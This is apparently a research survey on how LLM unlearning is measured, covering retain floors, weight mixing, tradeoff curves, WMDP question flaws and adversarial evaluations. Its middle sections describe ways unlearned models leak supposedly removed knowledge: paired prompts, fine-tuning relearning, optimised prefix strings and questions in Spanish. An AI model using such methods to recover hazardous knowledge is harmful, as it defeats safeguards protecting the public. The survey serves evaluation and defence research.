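One simple remedy is to reject every model that falls below a minimum retain score and rank the rest by forgetting. The organisers of SemEval-2025 did this with MMLU, and *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* does it with a perplexity limit of 10. That paper also varied the limit and found that its method leaked the least at every limit from 5 to 50. Checking a range of limits takes almost no extra compute because it requires no retraining.

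Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, provide results that show how much the definition of the floor matters. Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU) is an addition to other methods. At each training step, it compares the gradient for forgetting with the gradient for the retain corpus. If following the first would damage retention, GRU removes the part that conflicts:

corrected g_forget = g_forget + (max(−⟨g_forget, g_retain⟩, 0) ÷ ‖g_retain‖²) × g_retain

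The table gives some of their results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. The last two columns show the MMLU score as a share of the original model's, first directly and then after subtracting from both scores the 25 points expected from guessing.

| | WMDP biology | MMLU | Share of MMLU kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 42 | 0 |
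| NPO | 26.6 | 30.3 | 52 | 16 |
| NPO with gradient difference | 27.1 | 47.2 | 81 | 67 |
| The same with GRU | 26.4 | 50.3 | 87 | 76 |
| RMU, retain weight 100 | 26 | 41 | 71 | 48 |

If a method must keep at least 85% of the original MMLU score, only NPO with gradient difference and GRU passes. If it must keep 85% of the points above chance, none passes. The second requirement is better, because a model that only guesses still keeps 43% of Zephyr-7B's raw score.

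RMU fails both versions of the floor here, but the RMU model from Li and colleagues kept 57.1 on MMLU and would have passed both easily. The GRU paper used a retain weight of 100 instead of 1,200 because the official code had proved unstable. A floor therefore tests a method at a particular setting, and failing it doesn't show that the method is bad.

### Mixing weights to reach the floor

Wang and colleagues get around this by weakening each unlearned model until it meets the floor. They average its parameters with those of the original model, one by one:

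θ_mixed = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_unlearned

When α is 0, this gives the original model, and when α is 1, the unlearned one. They call the procedure "unlearning with control", and it works as follows:

1. Measure the original model's extraction strength on the authors it should remember, and multiply it by a threshold τ. They used 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a small model, and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B.
2. Mix the two models with α = 0.5 and measure the result on the same authors.
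3. If the mixture meets the target, try a larger α, halfway to the smallest value that has failed. If not, try a smaller one, halfway to the largest value that has passed.
4. Repeat this for a set number of rounds to approach the largest α that still meets the target.
5. Compare the mixed models on the targeted authors only.

The search works because retention falls fairly steadily as α rises, and it needs no further training. A developer could release the mixed model. The table gives extraction strength before and after mixing in the experiment with 5% of the authors.

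| | Targeted authors, before | Other authors, before | Targeted authors, after | Other authors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.403 | 0.711 |
| KL minimisation | 0.000 | 0.199 | 0.095 | 0.721 |
| NPO | 0.089 | 0.499 | 0.110 | 0.721 |

Once mixing had restored the gradient ascent model's recall of the other authors, the model could also recall most of what it was supposed to forget. NPO is clearly better than gradient ascent, which the original scores could not establish, and KL minimisation is slightly better than NPO at the same retention.

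No method was best in all six combinations of two models and three forget corpus sizes. Gradient difference and gradient ascent each came first twice, and KL minimisation and NPO once each. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent won by overfitting to the exact wording. In one of its two wins, its score on paraphrased questions about the targeted authors hardly changed, from 0.237 to 0.235.

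The matching is approximate. The target for Llama-2-7B was 90% of the original score, but the mixed models kept between 85% and 95%. This may be because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, whether or not that value passed. A ten-point difference in retention is large enough to affect a close comparison.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the threshold τ, although the paper says it stays the same. In the paper's own results for Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent falls from third of six methods when τ is 0.4 to last when τ is 0.9, while NPO rises from fourth to second. KL minimisation is first or tied for first throughout. The order is much steadier on Phi-1.5.

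A deeper objection is that the method would not have produced the mixed model on its own. In this experiment, RMU had already ruined the model before mixing, and averaging a ruined model with a good one may work worse than running RMU gently. Wang and colleagues reply that tuning is a poor alternative because it takes a lot of compute and small changes in settings cause jumps in the scores, so even an intensive search often misses the desired retention. That is a good practical reason for mixing, but the result still measures the method and the mixing together. Mixing also can't calibrate methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as GUARD-IT.

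The GRU paper uses this calibration to test its method at floors of 85%, 90% and 95% of the original model's usefulness on TOFU. It measures forgetting with TOFU's forget quality, a statistical comparison with a retrained reference model. On this logarithmic scale, 0 is ideal, and the unmodified Phi-1.5 scores −28.8 when the task is to forget 5% of TOFU's authors.

| Usefulness kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
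|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

GRU improves forgetting at every floor, and does so again when the target is 10% of the authors. This is good evidence for GRU on this model. But the best method to add GRU to depends on the floor, since gradient ascent with GRU is ahead at 85% and behind at 90% and 95%.

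The calibration also makes the forgetting look much less complete. Before mixing, NPO with GRU had a forget quality of −0.9, close to the ideal, but the model had lost about a quarter of its usefulness. Restoring usefulness to 85% worsened forget quality to −9.5.

### Comparing whole curves

With enough computing time, researchers can avoid choosing a floor. Shkabrii and colleagues traced a tradeoff curve for each of seven methods, including their own, PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token). PINT trains the model so that its activations on the forget corpus contain no information about the next token.

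To put different benchmarks on one scale, they need an endpoint for forgetting on each:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology and cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge | 25% accuracy, from guessing among four options |
| bioS | Occupations of fictitious people | 12.5% accuracy, from guessing among eight |
| TOFU and MUSE | Invented authors, news articles, books | The score of a retrained reference model |
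| Gaussian poisons | Random noise added to some training texts | A statistical test can no longer detect the noise |

They then rescale forgetting so that it is 0 for the original model and 1 at the endpoint. Utility is a fraction of the original model's, above guessing in the case of WMDP, and neither value can exceed 1. If u(f) is the best utility among all settings that forget at least as much as f, the method's score is the area under the curve:

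A = ∫₀¹ u(f) df

A method scores 1 if it reaches the endpoint with no loss of model utility, and 0 if it forgets nothing. PINT averages 0.95 and the best older method averages 0.90. PINT is first or within 1% of first on six of the eight benchmarks. Its lead is largest on the Gaussian poisons, where it makes the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with at most 63% for the other methods.

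The area under the curve is much harder to distort than a single point, but it gives every level of forgetting equal weight. Suppose one method loses no utility until it is 90% of the way to the endpoint, then destroys the model. Another loses utility evenly and still has 80% of it at the endpoint. Both have an area of 0.90. A developer who wants the hazardous knowledge gone should choose the second, because the first can't reach the endpoint with a usable model. For hazardous knowledge, the part of the curve near the endpoint matters far more than the rest, so papers should report utility at one or two high levels of forgetting alongside the area.

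The size of the search also affects the area. Trying an extra setting can raise a curve but never lower it, because each curve keeps only the best runs, including those that did well by luck. On the Gaussian poisons, Shkabrii and colleagues gave every method nine runs. On the other benchmarks, they widened each method's search until it covered the range from almost no change to full forgetting. This is a reasonable way to treat the methods fairly, but they may still get different numbers of runs.

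Comparing whole curves also doesn't resolve which forget test to use. When the test on MUSE's news articles consists of questions about the facts in them, the model loses at least a third of its utility under every method before it matches the retrained model. When the same runs are tested on whether the model can reproduce the articles word for word, PINT matches the retrained model with 91% of utility left, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

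### One number per model

Most papers report only one point per method, so they try to combine its two scores in a formula. The simplest is the retain score minus the forget score, which *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* uses. With MMLU as the retain test and the biology questions as the forget test, the unmodified Zephyr-7B gets −5.6 and RMU's version gets 25.9. A model that guesses on both tests gets 0, so this formula ranks a ruined model above the original.

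Multiplying the scores, or taking their harmonic mean, avoids this because the result is low if either score is near zero. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) subtracts the effect of guessing from both scores and multiplies them. The product is the area of the rectangle under a single point, a one-point version of the area that Shkabrii and colleagues use. But the choice between formulas can matter as much as the choice of method, as it did in the OpenUnlearning comparison.

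Some formulas make a method's score depend on which other methods are in the table. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) rescales each metric so that the best method in the table gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then takes a geometric mean. Applied to the biology and MMLU scores that Li and colleagues give for four methods on Zephyr-7B, this rule gives SCRUB 0.60. Leaving RMU out of the table raises SCRUB's score to 1.00, although the SCRUB model is unchanged. Scores like these should not be used outside the table in which they appear.

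A better anchor is the original model. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures both forgetting and damage relative to it. For multiple-choice questions, a second anchor is the score from guessing, which gives the share of the removable accuracy that a method has removed:

share removed = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 25)

The results of Li and colleagues for RMU on three models show what difference this makes. All scores are for WMDP's biology questions.

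| | Before | After | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the original score | Share of the distance to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 44.6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 40.8 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

RMU worked best on Yi-34B by every measure, but the order of the other two models depends on the measure. RMU lowered Mixtral's score by more points than Zephyr-7B's, and by a larger fraction of the original score. However, it closed slightly more of the gap between the original score and random guessing on Zephyr-7B, because Mixtral started further above chance and also ended further above it.

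The last column is the most sensible of the three, since no method should get credit for failing to push a model below guessing, or extra credit because the model knew a lot to begin with. But the gap of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error of Zephyr-7B's score after unlearning, which is about 1.3 points on the 1,273-question biology test, or 0.03 on this scale. The example shows that the order depends on the formula, but it doesn't show that RMU works better on Zephyr-7B.

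The hazardous knowledge a model retains matters more than the amount removed when deciding whether to release it. After removal, Mixtral still scores 9.0 points above guessing, Zephyr-7B 6.2 and Yi-34B 5.7.

Retention scores also need to be corrected for guessing, and papers often leave this out. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into parts of a model that a developer can remove. It reports forgetting as a share of accuracy above guessing, but for retention it reports that raw scores stay above 91% of the original. If a model starts at 58.1% on MMLU, as Zephyr-7B does, keeping 91% of its raw score means keeping only 84% of its accuracy above guessing.

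### What no rescaling can align

These remedies all put results on a common scale only if the corpora and tests were already the same. PINT lowered Llama-3-70B's cybersecurity accuracy from 53.0% to 27.6%, which is 0.91 of the distance to random guessing. The same formula gives 0.84 for RMU on Yi-34B, on nominally the same test. The gap could come from the difference in models or in the text each team protected. Shkabrii and colleagues protected general biology papers and ordinary computing text, while Li and colleagues protected WikiText. The gap could also come from the evaluation program, because Shkabrii and colleagues used a later version.

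*EvoMU* (2026) is a clearer case. It reports forgetting on WMDP's biology questions as 1 minus accuracy. On that scale, RMU's 31.2% accuracy on Zephyr-7B would become 0.69, and random guessing would score 0.75. But the two methods' results still wouldn't be comparable, because *EvoMU* uses the questions themselves as its forget set, while RMU never trained on them.

A larger area under a tradeoff curve may also come from better forget and retain text rather than from the method. Mixing weights can give two models the same MMLU score, but it can't undo the effect of training them on different text.

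### Is 25% the right target?

Anchoring a scale at 25% assumes that a model without hazardous knowledge would have to guess. *SHRED* argues that this is doubtful because many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the forget corpus. Models trained on filtered text have also scored above 25%.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) adds a different reason. Its human raters read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge at all. A method that removed only dangerous knowledge would leave the model's accuracy on those 20 unchanged. Gemma 2 9B, the model in this experiment, started at 58%, so the lowest score it should reach is

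(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

The paper calls this estimate conservative because the harmless questions tend to be basic ones, which the model answers better than average. If the model answered all of them correctly, the floor would be 37%, the same score that the paper's own method reached. The researchers therefore have an interest in a high floor, and 128 questions is a small sample. But the basic point is sound, and anyone can check it by rating more questions.

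Moving the anchor by a few points changes the scale a lot here because Zephyr-7B starts at only 44.0% on cybersecurity. If the same proportion of questions is harmless, its floor is about 28.0% rather than 25%, and RMU's 28.2% covers 99% of the distance to the floor instead of 83%. A method that reached 25% would then look better than RMU on the usual scale only because it had also removed harmless knowledge.

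A model can also score 25% without having lost the hazardous knowledge. In the GRU paper, gradient ascent and gradient difference, each with and without GRU, all score exactly 24.74% on the biology questions. Four separately trained models would be unlikely to get identical scores by guessing independently, so they probably choose the same letter every time, and their scores don't show what they know. Even a model that works well can retain knowledge that the test doesn't detect. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU's version of Zephyr-7B scored near chance, then regained almost 28 points in a fine-tuning attack. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, RMU and SimNPO both ended within about a point of 25% on Llama-3-8B, although RMU held up much better when attackers tried to extract the knowledge.

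For now, 25% is the most practical zero point for a scale, because everyone can calculate it without agreeing on which questions are harmless. But treating it as a goal encourages researchers to keep training after the hazardous knowledge is gone. A benchmark could fix this by having experts mark the harmless questions and scoring them separately, as part of the retain test.

### Who should choose the acceptable loss?

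None of the formulas can determine how much harmless ability is worth giving up. Researchers decide this when they pick a floor, which ranges from 75% of the original MMLU score at SemEval to 95% of extraction strength in the work on mixing weights. They rarely justify the number, and many pick it for a comparison that includes their own method.

An overall percentage also hides who bears the loss, since virologists and security professionals would notice damage that barely changes the average. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a model that starts at Zephyr-7B's 58.1% could drop to guessing in five subjects where its scores were average and still keep 95% of its overall score. Those five would not be a random selection, because unlearning first damages subjects related to the removed knowledge. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, the paper's method kept general scores on Gemma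 4 above 91% of the original, but both that method and RMU dropped to about 60% on subjects close to hazardous biology.

Li and colleagues made a judgement of this kind openly when they chose not to unlearn chemistry. Their proposal to give approved experts the original model also affects this judgement, because a developer can accept a larger loss of virology in the public version if virologists can still use the original. The same loss is much harder to justify when the weights are public and there is only one version.

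The inventors of a method are badly placed to set the floor because they benefit from one that suits their results. A developer knows what its users need, but most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. The people who would lose useful knowledge and those responsible for public safety should therefore both take part in the choice. They should set separate floors for general ability and for subjects closely related to the hazard before anyone sees the results. Researchers can publish the whole curve for each floor's test, so that a hospital laboratory and a government agency can choose different operating points from the same experiment.

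## Would scores on one agreed benchmark be trustworthy?

If researchers agreed on one set of corpora, tests, floors and formulas, their scores would become comparable. But the scores could still be inaccurate measures of the knowledge left in the models, and when researchers all compete on the same questions, exploiting quirks of the test may be the easiest way to improve a score.

Thaker and colleagues made this objection in 2024, with experiments on TOFU, WMDP and other benchmarks chosen for their popularity. Their questions were in ordinary English and stayed on the benchmark's subject. They deliberately avoided real attacks and used no specially optimised strings of characters. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker.

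### Small changes to the questions

Each TOFU question is about one invented author. Thaker and colleagues combined two questions in one prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. In their example, a model retrained without the first author behaved as it should, making up an answer to the first question and answering the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals refused to answer either. ECO uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material and then scrambles the model's input. It classified the combined prompt as harmless, and the model answered both questions correctly.

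Over the whole test, the refusal-trained model and ECO both did much worse on the remembered authors when the questions came in pairs. Gradient ascent's score barely changed, although it was the lowest of the three when the questions came separately.

A year later, the same group repeated the test in *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). They paired questions from TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a Harry Potter benchmark, and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question in each pair survived. With gradient ascent, this overlap fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on WMDP, and from 0.25 to 0.09 on RWKU, where the model was the newer Llama-3-8B. The stability of gradient ascent in 2024 therefore did not hold generally. NPO and SCRUB had similar drops.

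Hu and colleagues give no such score for the unmodified model, so these figures lack a control. That model's answers may also change when it is asked two questions at once. In one of their examples, the unmodified Zephyr-7B explains Euler's theorem differently when the question is paired with another than when it is asked alone. Some of the drop may therefore not be caused by unlearning.

For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues changed the retain test by replacing one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget corpus. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new answer might have been correct. The change should make a question easier, if anything, since one wrong answer is now absurd, and the unmodified Zephyr-7B generally scored higher. RMU's overall accuracy fell by 28%, and its accuracy on college biology by nearly 30%.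 These figures are probably percentage points, since Thaker and colleagues describe the result as near-random. RMU-LAT, the version with adversarial training, scored below random guessing in every category.

Hu and colleagues repeated this with a list of terms from the forget corpus instead of a single one:

| | Ordinary MMLU | One wrong answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |
| SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 |
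| Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| NPO with an added retain term | 57.6 | 59.5 |
| NPO | 57.5 | 56.8 |

RMU loses less than half as much as in 2024, but it still falls from first place to last. The other methods lose little. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other methods lower the probability of the hazardous terms themselves, so the model chooses them less often. Ling and colleagues, who altered MMLU questions in other ways in 2026, also found large losses for RMU and RMU-LAT. The 2024 result therefore still holds for RMU and its relatives, but not for unlearning methods in general.

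### High scores without unlearning

Nearly every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the names of authors to forget, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds one. The filter doesn't change the model, which still contains all the information it was supposed to forget. The filter made no mistakes when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. At 10% it missed one pair, which contained only a surname. It never blocked a question about the other authors.

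A filter that gives a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contains a listed name would score almost perfectly on plain accuracy, but it would fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model. A company that runs a model on its own servers could reasonably use such a filter. It would be useless for a model with public weights, because anyone could remove it, and no list of names covers hazardous biology.

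ECO's result on WMDP came from a classifier that relied on whether the word "college" appeared. The first version of ECO trained this classifier on test questions instead of the forget corpus. The evaluation program starts each question with a line naming its topic, and the harmless MMLU topics generally included "college", while the WMDP topics did not. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

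They then trained their own classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. It brought biology accuracy down to 31.7%, close to RMU's 31.2% on the full test, and kept virology accuracy at 49.4%, compared with 25.9% for RMU. It did much worse than RMU on cybersecurity, where it lowered accuracy only to 39.8%, compared with 28.2% for RMU. But when they trained the classifier on WMDP's corpora instead, it could not tell hazardous questions from harmless ones at all. They suspect that research articles look too different from multiple-choice questions. A classifier can therefore do well on unseen questions and still depend on their format.

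Thaker and colleagues found a simpler mistake in some papers, which used the same PKU-SafeRLHF questions for training and testing even though the dataset comes with a separate test set.

### What the WMDP questions measure

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they showed three larger models only the four possible answers, not the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if they had guessed independently at random.

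Removing those 405 questions leaves a "robust" subset of 868. O'Brien and colleagues also made a second subset of 1,076 questions by removing 197 that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer. In this second test, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

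The table shows accuracy in percent for their own filtered and unfiltered models.

| | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Stronger filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

Even the models trained on filtered text score far above the 25% expected from guessing on the removed questions, so shortcuts clearly help. But the stronger filter lowered accuracy on those questions by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the questions that stayed. If models answered the removed questions purely through shortcuts, taking biology out of the training data should have lowered their scores less. Some of the removed questions do require biology. One lists four statements about the enzyme that copies the influenza genome, and only one is true, so a model that knows virology can pick it without seeing the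 question. A standard could keep these questions and report them separately.

Changing the test's format affected the order of models more than cleaning the test did. O'Brien and colleagues also tested six other open models, and all seven scored lower on the robust subset but stayed in the same order. When the options were hidden, Tulu-3 8B overtook Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored higher on the other two versions. The format also affected which protection looked better. Circuit breaking (RR above) did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions but slightly worse when the options were hidden.

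The cybersecurity questions have a different problem, since many ask about things the forget corpus doesn't cover. *SHRED* used a keyword search that matched 46.1% of the correct answers to the corpus, but on reading the first five matches, it found only one that was genuine. One of the false matches paired a question about Windows passwords with a document about attacking a phone's graphics memory, because the answer contained "special" and the document contained "specially".

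From these five, *SHRED* estimates that the corpus covers 10–15% of the questions. Five is far too few for that estimate, because with one genuine match among them, the true proportion could be anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Blaming the benchmark also helps *SHRED*'s case, because its method lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 3 to 5 points.

One of the five questions is stronger evidence than the estimate. It asks for the output of a C program that repeatedly shuffles and combines numbers, so the model has to trace it step by step. A method that lowers accuracy on such questions has damaged an ordinary programming skill, but on WMDP this is counted as forgetting. *SHRED* still describes WMDP as useful for checking whether a model has kept a hazardous capability.

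### When two kinds of test disagree

Thaker and colleagues had warned that a model may reveal in one format what it seems to have forgotten in another. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve methods on WMDP with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added questions that the model had to answer in its own words. They conclude that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning worked. MMLU scores also understated the damage that methods such as NPO did to the model's written answers.

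The language of the question can matter too. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model unlearned with NPO that produced only nonsense when asked a WMDP biology question in English, but revealed the knowledge when the text was in Spanish. The example doesn't show how often this happens. The 2024 experiments would not have covered such a case, because they kept to each benchmark's original language.

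*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compares what a model answers with how it has changed inside. For a collection of texts C, TRIAGE measures how sensitive the model's loss L is to each parameter θᵢ:

Fᵢ(C) = average over texts in C of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

It then calculates how much the whole list of sensitivities has changed:

change(C) = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖ × 100%

It does this for hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and general text. Ideally, unlearning causes a much larger change on the hazardous text than on the other two. The paper compares these changes with the drops in accuracy on matching questions, using WMDP for the hazardous material and MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security sections for the harmless material from the same fields. The table shows four of the twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy losses as a percentage of the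 original score.

| | Internal change, hazardous text | Internal change, neighbouring text | Accuracy lost, hazardous questions | Accuracy lost, neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 17.8 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 6.9 | 55.1 | 57.4 |

NPO and DPO lower accuracy more on the hazardous knowledge than on neighbouring knowledge, but the internal measure gives the opposite result. Across all twelve methods, the two measures of selectivity have a correlation of −0.13, which is practically none.

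This doesn't show that the accuracy scores are wrong. A change in sensitivity doesn't prove that knowledge has gone, and the paper doesn't claim that its measure predicts damage. The measurements are also noisy. RMU is the only method the paper classes as partly localised on this model, based on a one-point difference between two figures whose margins of error overlap. The classification also depends on the model. RMU left Qwen3-32B's internals almost unchanged, but it changed Zephyr-7B's handling of neighbouring text at least as much as its handling of hazardous text. The measure is too uncertain for ranking methods, but researchers could use it to choose which models to test further.

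The paper's fine-tuning attack shows why a standard should not rank methods by resistance to relearning alone. Models treated with Adaptive-RMU regained 30 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions, while those treated with gradient ascent and two other destructive methods regained about one point or less. The destructive methods would top such a ranking because they had ruined the model so badly that little was left to recover.

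Attacks can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in TOFU. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors it had never encountered. A model's score can therefore rise after relearning on TOFU even if there was no earlier knowledge to recover.

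They raise a similar doubt about attacks that put an optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits, so the string could hold them.

A string long enough to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. To test whether a string can add information, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had memorised the WMDP biology test. Placing that string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a string can add information, but the case was unusually favourable because the copy already held all the answers.

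A control largely solves this problem. Dorna and colleagues used a reference model as the control in their relearning test, and *SHRED* did the same on TOFU, fine-tuning each model on 40 of the forgotten examples. The probability of the correct answers rose by 0.05 in the retrained reference model, 0.15 after SHRED, 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU, so relearning the examples explains only a small part of the rise for NPO and RMU. For WMDP, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could serve as an approximate control.

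### Can a shared test resist overfitting?

Held-out questions are the usual remedy for overfitting, and they work against methods that memorise particular questions. They would not have caught ECO's classifier, because the evaluation program would have put the same line before the hidden questions. The name filter would also have passed if the hidden questions named the authors. Thaker and colleagues therefore recommend holding out questions and whole formats, such as short answers when the public test is multiple-choice.

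Using several tests makes shortcuts harder to find. Replacing one wrong MMLU answer exposes RMU but not gradient ascent, while a test of general ability exposes gradient ascent when it has ruined the model. Averaging the scores would lose much of this benefit, as SHA256's top average at SemEval showed. Requiring a minimum score on each test is safer.

Revising a benchmark can remove bad questions, but readers can compare scores only if they can tell which version each paper used. WMDP's revision kept the old title. O'Brien and colleagues handled this better by naming their subsets, giving the number of questions in each, and publishing scores for the same models on the old and new versions. When a benchmark tests unlearning, the models scored on both versions should include unlearned ones, because Pan and Wang found that changing the prompt can shift an unlearned model's score while barely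 affecting the original model's.

Shared tests are also easier to correct. Thaker and colleagues found the "college" problem because the questions and the evaluation program were public and researchers had reported results for several methods on them. If every paper used its own test, the tests would have just as many flaws, but hardly anyone would have a reason to look for them.

Thaker and colleagues note that most papers kept using the benchmarks' original measures after other researchers had proposed better ones. So the field already has much of the overfitting that critics of a standard fear, without the comparability that a standard would bring. The risk of overfitting is therefore a weak reason to reject a standard, though it is a good reason to build one carefully.

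### One standard or several?

Thaker and colleagues ask researchers to state in every paper their threat model, meaning what an attacker can do. This includes whether the attacker can download the weights or only send questions, whether those questions are ordinary or specially constructed, and whether the attacker has a copy of the model from before unlearning. Like Yoon and colleagues, they would also reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call suppressing a whole topic "censorship" or "alignment".

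*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* makes a similar distinction but calls the removal of particular data "untraining" and the removal of a concept "unlearning". Most methods caused almost no internal change on TOFU. That may be fine for a few recently learned facts, but on WMDP it would suggest that the method had done nothing.

TOFU and MUSE are also poor benchmarks for measuring how much unlearning harms general ability. Fan and colleagues found that teaching a model the facts it must later forget made it substantially worse at following instructions, even before any unlearning. At the least, then, deleting data and removing hazardous knowledge need separate standards.

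Testing whether hazardous knowledge has been removed may require more than one kind of attack. According to Fan and colleagues, methods that push the model's predictions away from the original's, such as NPO, are generally better at resisting relearning from hazardous text. Methods that disturb activations, such as RMU, better resist fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose. A single robustness score would hide this difference, which matters because the two situations involve different people. The table shows how a small family of standards could divide the testing.

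| Situation | What others can do | Most important tests |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks for their data to be deleted | Check whether the model was trained on it | Comparison with a retrained reference model |
| A company runs a model on its own servers | Ask anything, in any format or language | Open questions, translations, attempts to get round safeguards |
| Public weights, adapted for ordinary purposes | Fine-tune on unrelated text | Hazardous knowledge after that fine-tuning |
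| Public weights, in the hands of an attacker | Fine-tune on hazardous text | Relearning, with a control model that never had the knowledge |

If there are several standards, researchers may pick the one on which their method wins. The last three rows should therefore share the same base model, corpora, retain tests and tuning budget, and differ only in the attack. Researchers would state in advance which situation their method is for. Running the other two attacks would add little work, because the unlearned model already exists, and readers could then see where the method fails as well as where it succeeds.

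## What can be shared when hazard data must stay secret?

Any of these standards would work best if researchers could inspect the data, rerun the tests and report mistakes. The organisers can publish everything when the data is about invented authors, but not when it covers weapons knowledge, because a forget corpus that specified exactly what a model should lose would also be a guide to building weapons. The questions in a precise test would reveal much of the same information. Even an unpublished collection is a risk because someone could leak or steal it, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* points out.

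Li and colleagues argue that secrecy also limited research on reducing hazardous capabilities, because before WMDP, companies and government institutions mostly tested models for them in private. They published WMDP as a public test, while acknowledging that it might serve as a roadmap for misuse.

### How WMDP stays near the hazard

The WMDP questions test knowledge close to the hazard. Some cover research that someone would need to understand first, and others cover a neighbouring topic or one component of a weapon that needs several. Li and colleagues assume that a model without this knowledge will also lack most of the dangerous knowledge.

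At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. A separate screening for sensitive content had three steps. First, experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped these immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the publication against US export controls on military and dual-use technology. The full set of questions cost over $200,000 to develop.

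Another team could follow the same steps and still flag different questions, because the experts relied on their own understanding of the risk. The public test also deliberately omits some areas of dual-use biology, which Li and colleagues say cannot appear in an open benchmark. Outsiders cannot tell how much is missing, and a model that scores 25% on the public questions may still know a lot about the missing areas.

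### The 122 withheld questions

While building the test, Li and colleagues found 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, so they moved them from the public set to a private test set. They then tested Zephyr-7B on both sets before and after unlearning with RMU. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after. In their summary of the first release, they report that CUT, the earlier version of RMU, also removed knowledge on both sets.

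This is evidence for using a public proxy. RMU trained the model on research papers, without using either set of questions, yet it also reduced the model's knowledge of material that experts considered too sensitive to publish.

But the evidence is weak. With 122 questions, a score near 31% has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of several points between the private and public scores could go undetected. The private questions also came from the same writing process as the public test, so they may share its flaws, such as correct answers that are longer than the wrong ones.

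The result may not apply to other methods either. *RepSelect*, for example, builds its biology forget corpus from public WMDP questions, so a method like it could do very well on the public test while leaving intact the knowledge that the private questions test. Running such methods on the private questions would be an ideal check, but outsiders can't do that or repeat the original test. Whoever holds the questions could run other teams' released models on them once and publish each model's accuracy with its margin of error. That would show whether the result holds beyond RMU without releasing any questions.

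### Who can get the corpora

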